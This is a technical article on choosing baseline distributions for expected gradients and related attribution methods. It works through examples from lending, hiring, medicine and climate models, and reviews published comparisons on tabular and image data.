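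Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the games a catch-22, since one requires a model of the data and the other requires unrealistic inputs. Expected gradients is a good choice for debugging a particular network because it reliably assigns zero to unused features and needs no extra model, but it is the wrong method for finding proxies.

### Are Shapley values measures of importance?

Kumar and colleagues also object to Shapley values as importance measures even when features are independent, which makes the games equivalent. They consider a model that multiplies $d$ independent features, each with mean zero. If any feature is unknown, the expected product is zero. Only the last feature added changes the payoff, so each feature gets $f(x)/d$, even if the features have different values.

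The model is multilinear, so this result applies exactly to expected gradients. With two features and the input $(10, 0.1)$, the output is 1 and each feature gets one half. Equal shares are a defensible way to divide credit for a product, since neither factor can produce it without the other, but they don't measure sensitivity. Adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by 1 per cent.

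Attributions can also mislead a person who wants to change an outcome. Kumar and colleagues use a score $f(x) = 2 - (x - 1)^2$, where $x$ has a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in the population. The average score is 0. Someone with $x = 1$ has a score of 2, so the single feature gets an attribution of +2. Any change to $x$ would lower this person's score, even though the positive attribution might suggest raising $x$ further. With only one feature, expected gradients must also give +2, by completeness.

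Schut and colleagues cite a more general result from 2024, in which Bilodeau and colleagues show that complete and linear attribution methods can do no better than random guessing on certain tasks, including finding changes that would improve a person's outcome and detecting reliance on spurious features. Expected gradients is linear for a fixed $D$ and complete in the averaged sense, so averaging over baselines does not obviously avoid these limits. Schut and colleagues reply that the limits concern particular tasks, and that users should check whether a method's properties suit their question. That answers the objection only for users who have a precise question. Kumar and colleagues cite a study in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP output and still relied on it to decide whether a model was ready for use.

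Kumar and colleagues also object to using an average as the point of comparison. People usually ask why one thing happened rather than another, and an attribution relative to an average explains why the output is $f(x)$ rather than $\mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[f(x')]$, which may not be an outcome anyone could have had. If a model gives half of all patients a risk near 0 and the other half a risk near 1, the average is about 0.5, and no patient has that risk. Kumar and colleagues point to Merrick and Taly's alternative, which compares the input with individual reference cases. Expected gradients already computes such comparisons before averaging them, so what each comparison means depends on which cases $D$ contains.

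## Choosing real data as baselines: what is the input being compared with?

The simplest baseline distribution is a set of real inputs, usually from the training data. The choice of inputs determines which comparison the attributions explain. Merrick and Taly (*The Explanation Game*, 2019) argue that the person who wants the explanation should choose this comparison deliberately. They cite research in cognitive psychology suggesting that people explain a surprising outcome by contrasting it with normal ones, and that the contrast has to be relevant. For example, if grading software gives a student's work a B+, they would compare it with work that got an A−, the next grade up, rather than with the whole class's work.

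### One applicant, five comparisons

Suppose a lender scores loan applicants with the linear model $f = 0.5 \times \text{income} - \text{debt}$, where both amounts are in tens of thousands of dollars. One applicant has an income of 4 and a debt of 3, so the score is −1, and the lender rejects the application.

A linear model has the same slope everywhere, so integrated gradients from a baseline $x'$ gives feature $i$ its weight $w_i$ times the difference $x_i - x'_i$. Averaging over the baseline distribution $D$ gives

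$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = w_i\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D}[x'_i]\big)$$

For this model, then, only the mean of each feature in $D$ matters:

| Baselines | Mean income and debt | Average score | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5 and 2 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| Approved applicants | 8 and 1 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| Rejected applicants | 3 and 3.5 | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
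| Approved applicants with similar incomes | 4 and 1 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| The same applicant a year ago | 6 and 2.5 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

All five rows are correct explanations of the same score from the same model. When this applicant is compared with all applicants, debt hurts twice as much as income does. When the comparison is with approved applicants, the two hurt equally. When it is with other rejected applicants, both features help, because this applicant earns a little more and owes a little less than most of them.

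The first and last rows have the same average score, so their attributions have the same sum, −1.5, but the split is reversed. Debt is the main problem when the applicant is compared with all applicants, while the fall in income from 6 to 4 is the main problem when the comparison is with the applicant's own situation a year ago. Interpreting the attributions therefore requires knowing which baselines produced the average score, as well as the score itself.

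The comparison with rejected applicants shows two points in the applicant's favour, so it does little to explain to the applicant why the bank refused the loan. It might be useful to a loan officer deciding which rejected applications deserve a second look.

### All training data

If $D$ is the whole training set, an absent income means the income of a randomly drawn applicant. The attributions then show what makes this input's score differ from the average score. This is a reasonable default for a developer who knows the data well.

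Using real data as baselines has the side effect of giving common feature values little credit. Merrick and Taly give the example of a moving company whose model recommends hiring only men who are good at lifting. In their data, 10 per cent of applicants are women, none of them good lifters, 40 per cent are men who are not good lifters, and 50 per cent are men who are.

The model multiplies two binary features, being male and lifting well, so it is multilinear and expected gradients gives the same attributions as random-baseline Shapley. For a man who lifts well, the output is 1. If the baseline is a woman who can't lift well, each feature gets 0.5. If it is a man who can't lift well, lifting gets 1. If it is another man who lifts well, both features get 0. Averaging over the whole dataset gives 0.05 for being male and 0.45 for lifting.

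The model treats the two features identically and never recommends a woman. Being male gets a small attribution only because 90 per cent of the baselines are also male. If only the women were used as baselines, each feature would get 0.5.

This also makes it easy to hide a feature's influence through the choice of background dataset. If the company used only male baselines, being male would get an attribution of exactly zero. *RelShap* (2026) cites work by Laberge and colleagues showing that a manipulated or heavily skewed background can substantially distort SHAP explanations. According to *RelShap*, choosing between the training data and the full dataset matters little as long as the two have similar distributions. That fits the formula for linear models, where two datasets with the same means give the same attributions.

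When the baseline distributions differ, adding more samples will not make the results agree. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that a finite background dataset defines its own distribution, so changing the dataset changes the quantity that the method approximates.

### One class or outcome group

Another option is to use only cases with a different outcome, such as approved loans. An absent income then means the income of someone who got the loan. Merrick and Taly tried this with a model that predicts loan defaults from Lending Club data. They picked a high-income borrower whose predicted risk of 0.28 was too high for approval under the cut-off they assumed.

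| Feature | Against all applications | Against accepted applications |
|---|---|---|
| Recently opened accounts | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Address information | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Debt-to-income ratio | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Credit score | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| Income | 0.00 | 0.02 |
| *Average prediction* | *0.14* | *0.05* |

Merrick and Taly say that without the second comparison, we would wrongly conclude that credit score, income and debt ratio had nothing to do with the rejection. They are right, but the changes are small, and recently opened accounts rank first in both comparisons. The attributions are Shapley values from a decision-tree model, which has no useful gradients, but the choice of reference cases works the same way for expected gradients.

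In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2021) distinguish two kinds of cases with "a different outcome": training cases whose recorded label differs from the input's, and cases for which the model predicts a different class. The second kind depends on the model's output, which creates other complications.

Albini and colleagues also object that both groups may contain people who are nothing like the applicant. Someone with a new account and no mortgage learns little from a comparison with homeowners who have banked there for decades, because the applicant can't change many of the differences.

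### Similar cases

Restricting $D$ to cases that resemble the input avoids such comparisons. In the applicant example, comparing only with approved people on similar incomes gives income an attribution of zero and debt an attribution of −2. Treating debt as absent now means replacing it with the debt of someone who earned about the same and got the loan.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2021) show the effect on a medical model in *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values*. They trained a neural network on the US health survey NHANES I to predict death within fifteen years, and explained its output for a 74-year-old man. Their method, DeepSHAP, also averages over single baselines, but it passes attributions back through the network layer by layer instead of integrating gradients.

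When the man was compared with everyone in the survey, his age and sex got much of the credit, since many of the others were younger or female. Chen and colleagues note that an epidemiologist would be unlikely to make this comparison. When he was compared only with older men, his sex got no credit and his age got less. His physical activity got much more, because older people are less active than the general population, so an active man stands out among them.

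Chen and colleagues recommend forming such groups with k-means, an algorithm that sorts records into a chosen number of clusters. They cluster on features that people cannot change but that define meaningful groups, such as age and sex. Each person's baselines then come from their own cluster. This may also make the model's inputs more realistic, since mixing two older men's records produces fewer odd combinations than mixing an older man's record with a young woman's.

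They tested this by replacing features, in order of attribution, with the average values for older men. Attributions from the matched baselines did substantially better than attributions from the general population. Because the test uses older men for both the baselines and the replacement values, it confirms that the attributions explain the narrower comparison with older men, but it doesn't show whether that is the right comparison to make.

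Matching the baselines to the input on a feature leaves that feature with little or no credit, however heavily the model relies on it, because its value hardly varies within the matched group. This is fine if a doctor already knows that age matters and wants to see what else does. But if an auditor is checking whether a hiring model relies on sex, matching on sex would remove the attribution they need to see.

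Using similar cases as baselines also makes $D$ depend on the input. The attributions of two patients from different clusters are then relative to different average outputs, so ranking patients by the attribution of blood pressure, for instance, would compare values with different reference points. A dashboard that shows explanations side by side needs one fixed $D$, or at least a label on each explanation with its baseline group.

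Even a well-matched comparison does not tell people which way to change a feature. Albini and colleagues therefore report, with each attribution, whether the average baseline value is higher or lower than the input's. In the comparison with approved applicants, they would mark income as "higher" and debt as "lower". This works best when the baselines are close to the input, because a distant group's average may not be a realistic target.

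### One known earlier state

Sometimes the question determines the baseline, as when a bank asks why its latest forecast of credit losses differs from the previous one. According to *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, analysts often answer this by changing the inputs one at a time from their old values to their new ones and rerunning the forecast after each change. The resulting changes in the forecast always add up to the total difference, but each input's share depends on the order in which the inputs are changed. Integrated gradients avoids this problem by using the previous forecast's inputs as the baseline and attributing the difference in a way that doesn't depend on order.

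Here, no change in unemployment means that unemployment keeps its value from the first run. An input that did not change between the runs gets an attribution of zero, which is right for this question, although the same behaviour was a flaw in other settings.

Using a broader distribution of baselines changes the comparison. Suppose the first run predicts losses of 100, the second predicts 112, and the average prediction over a set of plausible reference runs is 90. The attributions for the second run sum to 12 if the first run is the only baseline, and to 22 if $D$ is the whole set. The whole set could be useful if the bank is unsure which earlier run to treat as the reference, but the resulting attributions do not explain the change of 12 between the two runs.

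Explaining both runs against the same broad $D$ and subtracting the attributions can give credit to inputs that never changed, even though the differences still sum to 12. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, a first run at $(1, 1)$, a second run at $(1, 3)$ and a shared baseline of $(0, 0)$. The attributions are 0.5 and 0.5 for the first run and 1.5 and 1.5 for the second, so each input gets a difference of 1, although only $x_2$ changed. Using the first run as the baseline correctly gives 0 to $x_1$ and 2 to $x_2$.

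The earlier state must also correspond to the current one, feature by feature. The forecasting paper lists several ways this fails at banks: the two runs may cover different loans, a new version of a model may have replaced the old code, or a manager's adjustment may be a yes-or-no decision with no meaningful halfway point. Some models also sort balances or loan attributes into brackets, so the output moves in steps and the gradient is zero almost everywhere. The paper suggests keeping such inputs as discrete players in a Shapley calculation and using gradients only for the continuous ones.

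### Four baselines for one climate map

A study of climate data shows how much these choices can change an explanation. In *Carefully Choose the Baseline*, Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2023) trained a small neural network on temperature maps from 70 runs of a climate model, each covering 1850 to 2100. From one year's map, the network predicts that year's global mean temperature, averaged over all runs. To do this well, it has to pick out the warming or cooling caused by outside influences such as greenhouse gases and ignore natural fluctuations such as El Niño.

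Given a simulated map for 2022, the network predicted 15.4°C, almost exactly the true value. Mamalakis and colleagues explained this prediction with integrated gradients from four different baselines:

| Baseline map | Output for the baseline | Difference to explain | Regions with the largest attributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero everywhere | about 0°C | +15.4°C | Most of the zone between 55°S and 55°N, parts of Antarctica |
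| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | +1.3°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | −0.3°C | North Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18.0°C | −2.6°C | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, North Pacific |

With the zero baseline, the attributions show that the Earth is warmer than freezing because the tropics and subtropics are warm. This is true but doesn't help a climate scientist understand global warming. With the baseline from 1850–1880, the attributions highlight regions that distinguish today's climate from the climate of that period, and the Himalayas go from minor to very important.

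The simulated year 2025, used as a baseline, has a strong El Niño-type pattern in the eastern tropical Pacific, so the input and the baseline differ a lot there. The region still gets little attribution. Blindness can't be the reason, because the distance factor $x_i - x'_i$ is large. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that the network has correctly learned to ignore El Niño, which the other maps show less clearly.

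They repeated the analysis with Deep SHAP and, for each baseline, got almost the same map as before. The choice of baseline therefore mattered much more here than the choice of method. They suspect that the two methods gave similar maps because the task is nearly linear. Near-linearity also means that using their average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline should give about the same result as expected gradients over the individual years, although they did not test this.

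Mamalakis and colleagues consider the choice of baseline important for classifiers too, but they see less need to compare several. They argue that the classes already supply the contrast, so a single baseline that carries no signal should be enough. The lending example counts against this. It also has two classes, yet the attributions changed when accepted applications replaced all applications as baselines. Asking why an applicant was rejected rather than accepted doesn't specify which accepted applicants to compare them with.

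### Blindness moves to the mean

For a linear model, averaging over real data only moves the baseline blindness it is meant to fix, because expected gradients equals integrated gradients from the mean of $D$ (see the formula for linear models). With all applicants as baselines, anyone with the mean income of 5 gets zero attribution for income, even if the weight on income rose from 0.5 to 50.

Zero is the correct attribution for income when the question is why this score differs from the average, because an average income does not move the score in either direction. It does not mean that the model ignores income.

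Many developers standardise their data so that each feature has a mean of zero, which makes an all-zeros baseline the same as the mean baseline. For a linear model, switching from that baseline to expected gradients over the training data leaves the attributions unchanged, apart from sampling noise.

In nonlinear models, computing attributions from the average baseline can give a different result from averaging the attributions computed from each baseline. Chen and colleagues argue that a single average baseline is the wrong choice for these models, and that one should average the attributions instead. Suppose a patient's risk is $f(x) = x^2$, where $x$ is the difference between some blood value and its healthy level, and half of the baselines have $x = -1$ and half have $x = 1$. A healthy patient has $x = 0$, which is also the mean of the baselines, so integrated gradients from the mean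 gives zero. The attribution against each real baseline is −1, so expected gradients gives −1, correctly crediting the healthy value with lowering the risk.

Even with real data as baselines, some values get zero attribution. With a single feature, completeness makes the attribution equal to $f(x)$ minus the average output. A patient with $x = 1$ has the average risk of 1, so the value gets no attribution even though it is unhealthy.

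For images, averaging over many baselines seems to help with the bias against dark pixels. Chen and colleagues explained a classifier of small colour photographs first with one black baseline and then with 1,000 random training images. Dark pixels were common and looked important, but they got little credit with the black baseline and a large share with the training images. The experiment used DeepSHAP, but they found the same bias in integrated gradients.

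In a more difficult case, Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a network to forecast the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that weather researchers often use as a simple example of chaos. The system's state has three variables, $x$, $y$ and $z$, and traces a shape like a butterfly, circling on one wing for a while before crossing to the other. Near the crossing, where $x$ and $y$ are close to zero, a tiny change can decide which wing the state circles next.

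The gradients of the network's forecast are largest in this region, but integrated gradients with the mean state as the baseline attributes little to any of the three variables there. The mean state lies between the two wings, so the states where small changes affect the forecast most are also among the closest to the baseline.

Higgs and colleagues also warn that a mean may be a state that never occurs, which is common in data with many variables. The Lorenz equations show why. Two of them are

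$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y$$

The wings mirror each other, so the long-run means of $x$ and $y$ are both zero. If $x$ and $y$ were ever both exactly zero, their rates of change would also be zero and they would stay there. A system that keeps crossing between the wings can therefore never pass through its mean state. The training data contains no such state, so the network's output there is an extrapolation, even if only a short one.

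Using real states as baselines would avoid that problem, but the variables would still get no credit at the centre. The equations keep their form when $x$ and $y$ both change sign, so every state on one wing has a mirror image on the other. For an input at the centre, a baseline and its mirror image give attributions for the forecast of $x$ that can be large but are equal in size and opposite in sign, so expected gradients averages them to zero. This cancellation is exact for the true equations and approximate for a network that has learned them. The mean baseline gives no credit there for a different reason, which is that its distance from the input is zero.

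### When opposite contrasts cancel

The applicant example can produce the same effect. Suppose 20 per cent of the baselines are approved applicants and 80 per cent are rejected ones. The attribution of income is then $0.2 \times (-2) + 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0$, and the attribution of debt is also zero. Both are zero because the applicant happens to match the average of this group, even though the model uses both features and nothing else.

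Merrick and Taly found a real example in a model that predicts hourly bike rentals. For one hour, it predicted 210 rentals, about 60 more than average. The hour of the day got an attribution of only 3, while temperature got 47. But in more than 60 per cent of the comparisons with individual reference cases, the hour had the largest attribution. It raised the prediction strongly in some comparisons and lowered it strongly in others.

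Their remedy is to keep the attributions for each reference case and look at how they vary before averaging. They recommend at least a plot and a measure of spread, such as the variance or the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values). Another option is to show a few representative comparisons instead of the mean.

If the individual values are kept, they can also be used to calculate a confidence interval for the mean without running the model again. If $s$ is the standard deviation of a feature's attributions over $N$ randomly drawn reference cases, the 95 per cent interval is approximately the mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 reference cases, the hour's mean attribution was −10, with an interval from −36 to 15. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0.0 and 5.1.

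The narrow interval shows that the mean is close to 3, but it doesn't show that 3 is a good summary of comparisons that point strongly in opposite directions.

The remedy of inspecting single comparisons also applies to expected gradients, which is also an average over single baselines. But the usual method samples only one random position on the line between each baseline and the input, so each value is a noisy estimate of that baseline's integrated gradients. The spread of these values then mixes real disagreement between baselines with noise from the choice of position. Inspecting single comparisons therefore requires several positions per baseline.

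Merrick and Taly also grouped the reference cases by running k-means on the attributions. Chen and colleagues cluster people by their features before computing any attributions, while this approach looks for patterns afterwards. The example is a model that estimates the probability that someone earns more than 50,000 dollars a year. For one well-educated person, it gave a surprisingly low probability, about 0.06. The table shows three of the five features:

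| Reference cases | Share of cases | Average prediction | Education | Capital gain | Marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 0.24 | −0.01 | −0.03 | −0.10 |
| Cluster 1 | 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.15 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Cluster 2 | 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Cluster 3 | 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.06 | −0.70 | −0.12 |
| Cluster 4 | 28.0% | 0.31 | +0.08 | 0.00 | −0.21 |
| Cluster 5 | 2.1% | 0.67 | −0.47 | +0.01 | −0.14 |

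Education helps this person in comparison with cluster 4 and hurts in comparison with clusters 1 and 5, and these effects nearly cancel, so education looks irrelevant on average. Capital gain has a very large effect in comparison with cluster 3, where people with high capital gains have a predicted probability of almost 1, but there are so few of these people that this effect barely changes the average.

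More than half of the cases are in cluster 2. Their predictions are about as low as this person's, so comparing with them only pulls the averages towards zero. Someone who wants to know why the prediction is so low could leave them out.

The clusters only summarise the model's behaviour for one input. The user has to choose how many to make and then work out who is in each. Cluster 5 covers about one case in fifty, so a small background dataset could easily miss it. But the method can reveal a useful contrast that nobody had thought to look for, and the user can then choose $D$ deliberately to examine it.

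### Early tests on tabular data

Some researchers have looked for a baseline that works best in general. In *On Baselines for Local Feature Attributions*, Haug, Zürn and colleagues (2021) compared six kinds of baseline on five tabular datasets, including credit card fraud, spam and criminal reoffending, using four attribution methods, among them integrated gradients. For each combination, they replaced the most highly attributed features with random noise and measured how far the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell. A steep fall suggests that the model needed those features.

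No baseline was best throughout. Four did well on average: a constant, a blurred copy of the input, the input with Gaussian noise, and an expected value computed from a sample of training data. Two others, a baseline with each feature drawn uniformly from its valid range and the training example farthest from the input, did poorly and often struggled to beat a random ranking of the features.

Haug and colleagues suggest that baselines work better the more closely they follow the distribution of the data. Uniform draws can produce combinations of values that never occur in real records, and the farthest example may be an outlier. The good result for the constant baseline may also fit this pattern. They standardised the continuous features, so if the constant was zero, as in their example, it was the mean of those features in the training data.

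The study is small, and its networks had only one hidden layer. Its test also doesn't fully measure the quality of an explanation. A fall in accuracy can show that some baselines, such as the uniform one, produce nearly random rankings. It can't show whether a rejected applicant should be compared with everyone, with approved applicants or with their own finances a year ago, because the model depends on the same features in all three cases.

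## Artificial baselines: noise, blur and shuffled sequences

Real inputs are awkward baselines for some questions. Someone who asks why a network labelled a photograph "goldfinch" usually wants to know what in the picture mattered, but other photographs contain their own objects, which complicate the comparison. A developer may also have the network but not its training data. The usual alternative is an artificial baseline, such as random noise, a blurred copy of the photograph, or a shuffled DNA sequence.

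These baselines differ in how much of the input they keep. The attributions sum to the difference between the model's output on the input and its average output on the baselines, so they can only account for what the baselines lack.

### What each baseline keeps and removes

| Baseline | How to make it | What it keeps of the input | What it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Draw every pixel value at random from the valid range | Nothing | Everything, including the similarity of neighbouring pixels |
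| Gaussian noise around a fixed centre | Draw every value from a bell curve centred on, for example, mid-grey | Nothing | The same, but values near the centre are more common |
| Gaussian noise around the input | Add random noise to every value of the input | Large shapes and average colours, if the noise is moderate | Fine detail |
| Blur | Replace every pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings | Large shapes and average colours | Edges and texture |

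Blur removes information unevenly, though it fits most people's idea of a picture with information missing. If each pixel in the row 0, 0, 0, 9, 9, 9 is replaced with the average of itself and its immediate neighbours, the row becomes 0, 0, 3, 6, 9, 9. Only the two middle pixels change, so only they can get any attribution. Sturmfels and colleagues warn in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* that blur favours pixels that differ from their neighbours. Unless the blur is very wide, the middle of a large black patch stays black and gets no attribution, just as with a black baseline. Blur also gives only one baseline per input unless its width is drawn at random, so EG with a fixed-width blur is the same as IG.

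Another possible baseline is as far from the input as the valid range allows. It replaces every dark value with the lightest possible value and every light value with the darkest, so no pixel matches its baseline. But the result is a high-contrast negative that still contains a lot of information about the original photograph.

Independent noise keeps nothing of the input. In a single draw, some pixels happen to be close to their input values and get almost no attribution, which leaves speckles on the map. Averaging over many draws removes the speckles. For a linear model, the average would equal IG from a plain image in the noise's mean colour, so pixels of that colour would still get no attribution. Noise therefore gives a different result from the plain image only where the network is nonlinear.

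Gaussian noise can fall outside the range of valid pixel values, so out-of-range values must be redrawn or clipped to the nearest limit. With redrawing, a very wide Gaussian approaches uniform noise, whereas with clipping it approaches random black and white. On a scale from −1 to 1, clipping a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 puts 16 per cent of the values at each limit. The clipped noise has a standard deviation of 0.72, compared with 0.58 for uniform noise on the same scale.

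### Noise around the input and SmoothGrad

EG with noise around the input resembles an older method, SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of an input to make them look cleaner. Sturmfels and colleagues derive the relation. Let $D$ be a normal distribution with mean $x$ and variance $\sigma^2$ in every feature. Each baseline is then $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the noise. It follows that $x - x' = -\varepsilon$, and the point at position $\alpha$ on the line is

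$$x' + \alpha(x - x') = x + (1 - \alpha)\,\varepsilon$$

Putting both into the formula for expected gradients gives

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\varepsilon,\,\alpha}\left[-\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

(Their article prints $\varepsilon_i$ without the minus sign, which would reverse the sign of every attribution.) The variant of SmoothGrad that multiplies the gradient by the input is

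$$\mathrm{SG}_i(x) = \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\varepsilon}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial f(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right]$$

SmoothGrad multiplies the gradient by the noisy input, while EG multiplies it by only the noise, with the sign reversed. SmoothGrad also takes the gradient only at the noisy input, where $\alpha = 0$, while EG takes it at random positions between the noisy input and the original input.

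The first difference changes what the average measures, although the formulas look alike and Sturmfels and colleagues call the methods quite similar. For a linear model with weights $w_i$, the gradient is the same everywhere, so SmoothGrad gives $w_i x_i$, while EG gives $-w_i$ times the average noise, which is zero for every feature. This also follows from completeness, since noise that averages to zero does not change a linear model's average output.

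For a smooth nonlinear model, a standard identity for the normal distribution (integration by parts) turns the factor $\varepsilon_i$ into a second derivative:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = -\sigma^2 \mathop{\mathbb{E}}_{\varepsilon,\,\alpha}\left[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{\partial^2 f\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i^2}\right] \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i^2}$$

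The approximation holds for small $\sigma$, so EG with noise around the input measures how sharply the output curves there, while SmoothGrad measures its slope. With $f(x) = x^2$, $x = 3$ and $\sigma = 1$, EG gives $-1$, which is the output at the input (9) minus the average output over the noisy copies (10), and SmoothGrad gives 20.

This can mislead anyone who judges the maps by eye. Take $f = 3x_1 + x_2$ with $\sigma = 1$, where both exact attributions are zero. An estimate from 500 samples is off by about 0.11 on average for $x_1$ and about 0.04 for $x_2$, with a random sign. Sturmfels and colleagues plot absolute values, as is common for images, which hides the sign. A map of pure sampling error would therefore show the feature with the larger weight as brighter and could be mistaken for an explanation. The attributions in practice are not all zero, because real networks are not linear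 and limiting the noise to the valid range shifts the average baseline of very dark and very light pixels. Still, noise around the input is a poor choice for finding out what the network responds to in the picture as a whole.

Sturmfels and colleagues also suggest a possible reason why such maps look smooth. In photographs, neighbouring pixels have similar values, so a network can often rely on one pixel of a group and ignore the rest. Independent noise breaks up the group, and the credit may then spread across all of its pixels. They did not test this explanation.

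### The first comparison on photographs

In January 2020 Sturmfels and colleagues compared these baselines on 1,000 ImageNet photographs that Inception V4 classified correctly, using 500 samples for every method. They replaced the highest-attribution pixels with either a mean value or a blurred version, and tracked how fast the network's output for the correct class fell.

Real training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline did equally well when the removed pixels were replaced with blurred ones, which suggests that the test favours baselines that resemble the replacement pixels. Another test removed a box around each attribution map's centre of mass. All baselines scored about the same, and only slightly better than random maps, perhaps because the object is usually near the middle of the photograph.

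They did not say which baseline was best. They tried one width of blur and one of Gaussian noise, choices they call somewhat arbitrary, and they note that constant baselines usually need fewer samples than distributions, so using 500 samples may favour the constants. The comparison is now mostly of historical interest, but it used the same number of samples for training images and uniform noise, which later work didn't clearly do.

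The good result for uniform noise also contrasts with the tests on tabular data by Haug and colleagues, where uniform draws often did little or no better than a random ranking. One likely reason is that all pixels share a scale on which every value is common. In a table of loan applicants, a uniform draw from the full range of incomes would nearly always give a very high income.

### Separating the baseline from the path

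By 2026, several groups had proposed replacing IG's straight path with a curved one made by an image generator. These methods run the generator backwards from the photograph to a noise image, then follow the generator's route from the noise back to the photograph. The images along this route are supposed to be more realistic than a cross-fade, which should make the gradients more reliable.

Kavak and Wachinger object that these methods change two things at once, because they replace the black baseline with noise as well as bending the path. They write any path from a baseline $x'$ to the input $x$ as a straight line plus a deviation:

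$$\gamma(\alpha) = x' + \alpha(x - x') + \xi(\alpha), \qquad \xi(0) = \xi(1) = 0$$

The baseline determines the total attribution, $f(x) - f(x')$. The deviation $\xi$ can only move credit from one feature to another, and in an additive model it doesn't change the attributions at all. Bending the path lets a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the input receive credit, because the pixel can take other values along the way.

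The argument for some of the generative methods relies on optimal transport, the theory of moving one distribution to another at the lowest total cost. Kavak and Wachinger show that the theory undermines this argument, because if the cost is squared distance, the best solution moves every noise image to its photograph in a straight line. The method is then IG from a particular noise baseline, so any improvement over ordinary IG has to come from the baseline.

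They tested this on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, 1,480 of cat and dog breeds from Oxford-IIIT Pet and 1,020 of flowers from Flowers-102. For each dataset they explained two classifiers, the convolutional network ResNet-50 and the vision transformer PVT-v2-B2, which makes six settings. They compared 15 methods on nine metrics. Five metrics measure whether the attributions match changes in the output when pixels are removed or added, three measure whether the highest attributions lie on the object, and one measures whether the attributions change when they are computed for a different class.

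To find the source of the gains, they simplified the generative methods one step at a time. First they straightened the path but kept the noise image that the generator had found for each photograph. Then they swapped these noise images among the photographs. Finally, they dropped the generator and drew a single baseline from clipped Gaussian noise. Each comparison consists of 48 statistical tests, one for each metric in each setting where it applies. The table shows how many tests favoured the simpler version, found no clear difference, or favoured the more complex one.

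| Comparison | With the PixelDiT generator | With a diffusion generator |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line against curved path | 10 / 25 / 13 | 33 / 12 / 3 |
| Swapped against matching noise images | 16 / 28 / 4 | 17 / 28 / 3 |
| One Gaussian baseline against the full generative method | 23 / 20 / 5 | 40 / 8 / 0 |

The curved paths from PixelDiT did slightly better than straight lines by this count, although six of their 13 wins came from a single metric, monotonicity correlation. The matching noise images seem to hurt more than they help, because swapping them improved the deletion score in all 12 combinations of generator and setting. A single random Gaussian baseline, which needs no generator, was at least as good as the full method in most tests.

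The next table gives averages over the six settings. Deletion and insertion measure the network's confidence as pixels are removed or added in order of attribution. Faithfulness correlation measures the correlation between the total attribution of random sets of values and the fall in output when those values are removed. Class similarity compares the map for the correct class with the map for a random other class, so a high value means the map hardly depends on which class is being explained.

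| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Faithfulness correlation (higher is better) | Class similarity (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 | 0.612 |
| EG, dataset images | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 | 0.478 |
| Generative path, diffusion | 0.156 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 0.613 |
| Generative path, PixelDiT | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.074 | 0.585 |
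| One Gaussian baseline | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 | 0.527 |
| One Gaussian baseline, 16 random paths | 0.099 | 0.417 | 0.078 | 0.545 |
| 16 Gaussian baselines, straight lines | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 | 0.400 |

Replacing the black baseline with one noise image halves the deletion score, and averaging over 16 noise images further improves every column. Kavak and Wachinger call the averaged version Expected Gaussian IG. It is expected gradients with a noise distribution, but with 100 steps along each line instead of one random position. It ranked first on seven of the nine metrics and second on the other two.

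Across the six settings averaged, the 16 noise baselines had the best deletion score in all six but the best insertion score in only four. In the other two, ResNet-50 on the pet and flower photographs, the absolute value of the plain gradient, which needs no baseline, did better on insertion (0.396 against 0.299 for pets, and 0.221 against 0.155 for flowers).

### Sixteen baselines or sixteen paths

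The last two rows of that table test which of two methods makes better use of extra computing time. Both use 16 paths with 100 steps each. One draws 16 noise baselines and connects each to the photograph with a straight line. The other, called stick-breaking path integration, draws 16 random paths from a single noise baseline. On these paths, each value moves from the baseline to the input on its own random schedule, usually making most of its change in a few large jumps. This is close to the random order of arrival that defines Baseline Shapley, so the method is closer to Baseline Shapley than IG is.

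Averaging over baselines did better than averaging over paths in 40 of the 48 tests and worse in one, with no clear difference in the other seven. Kavak and Wachinger conclude that path design is overrated.

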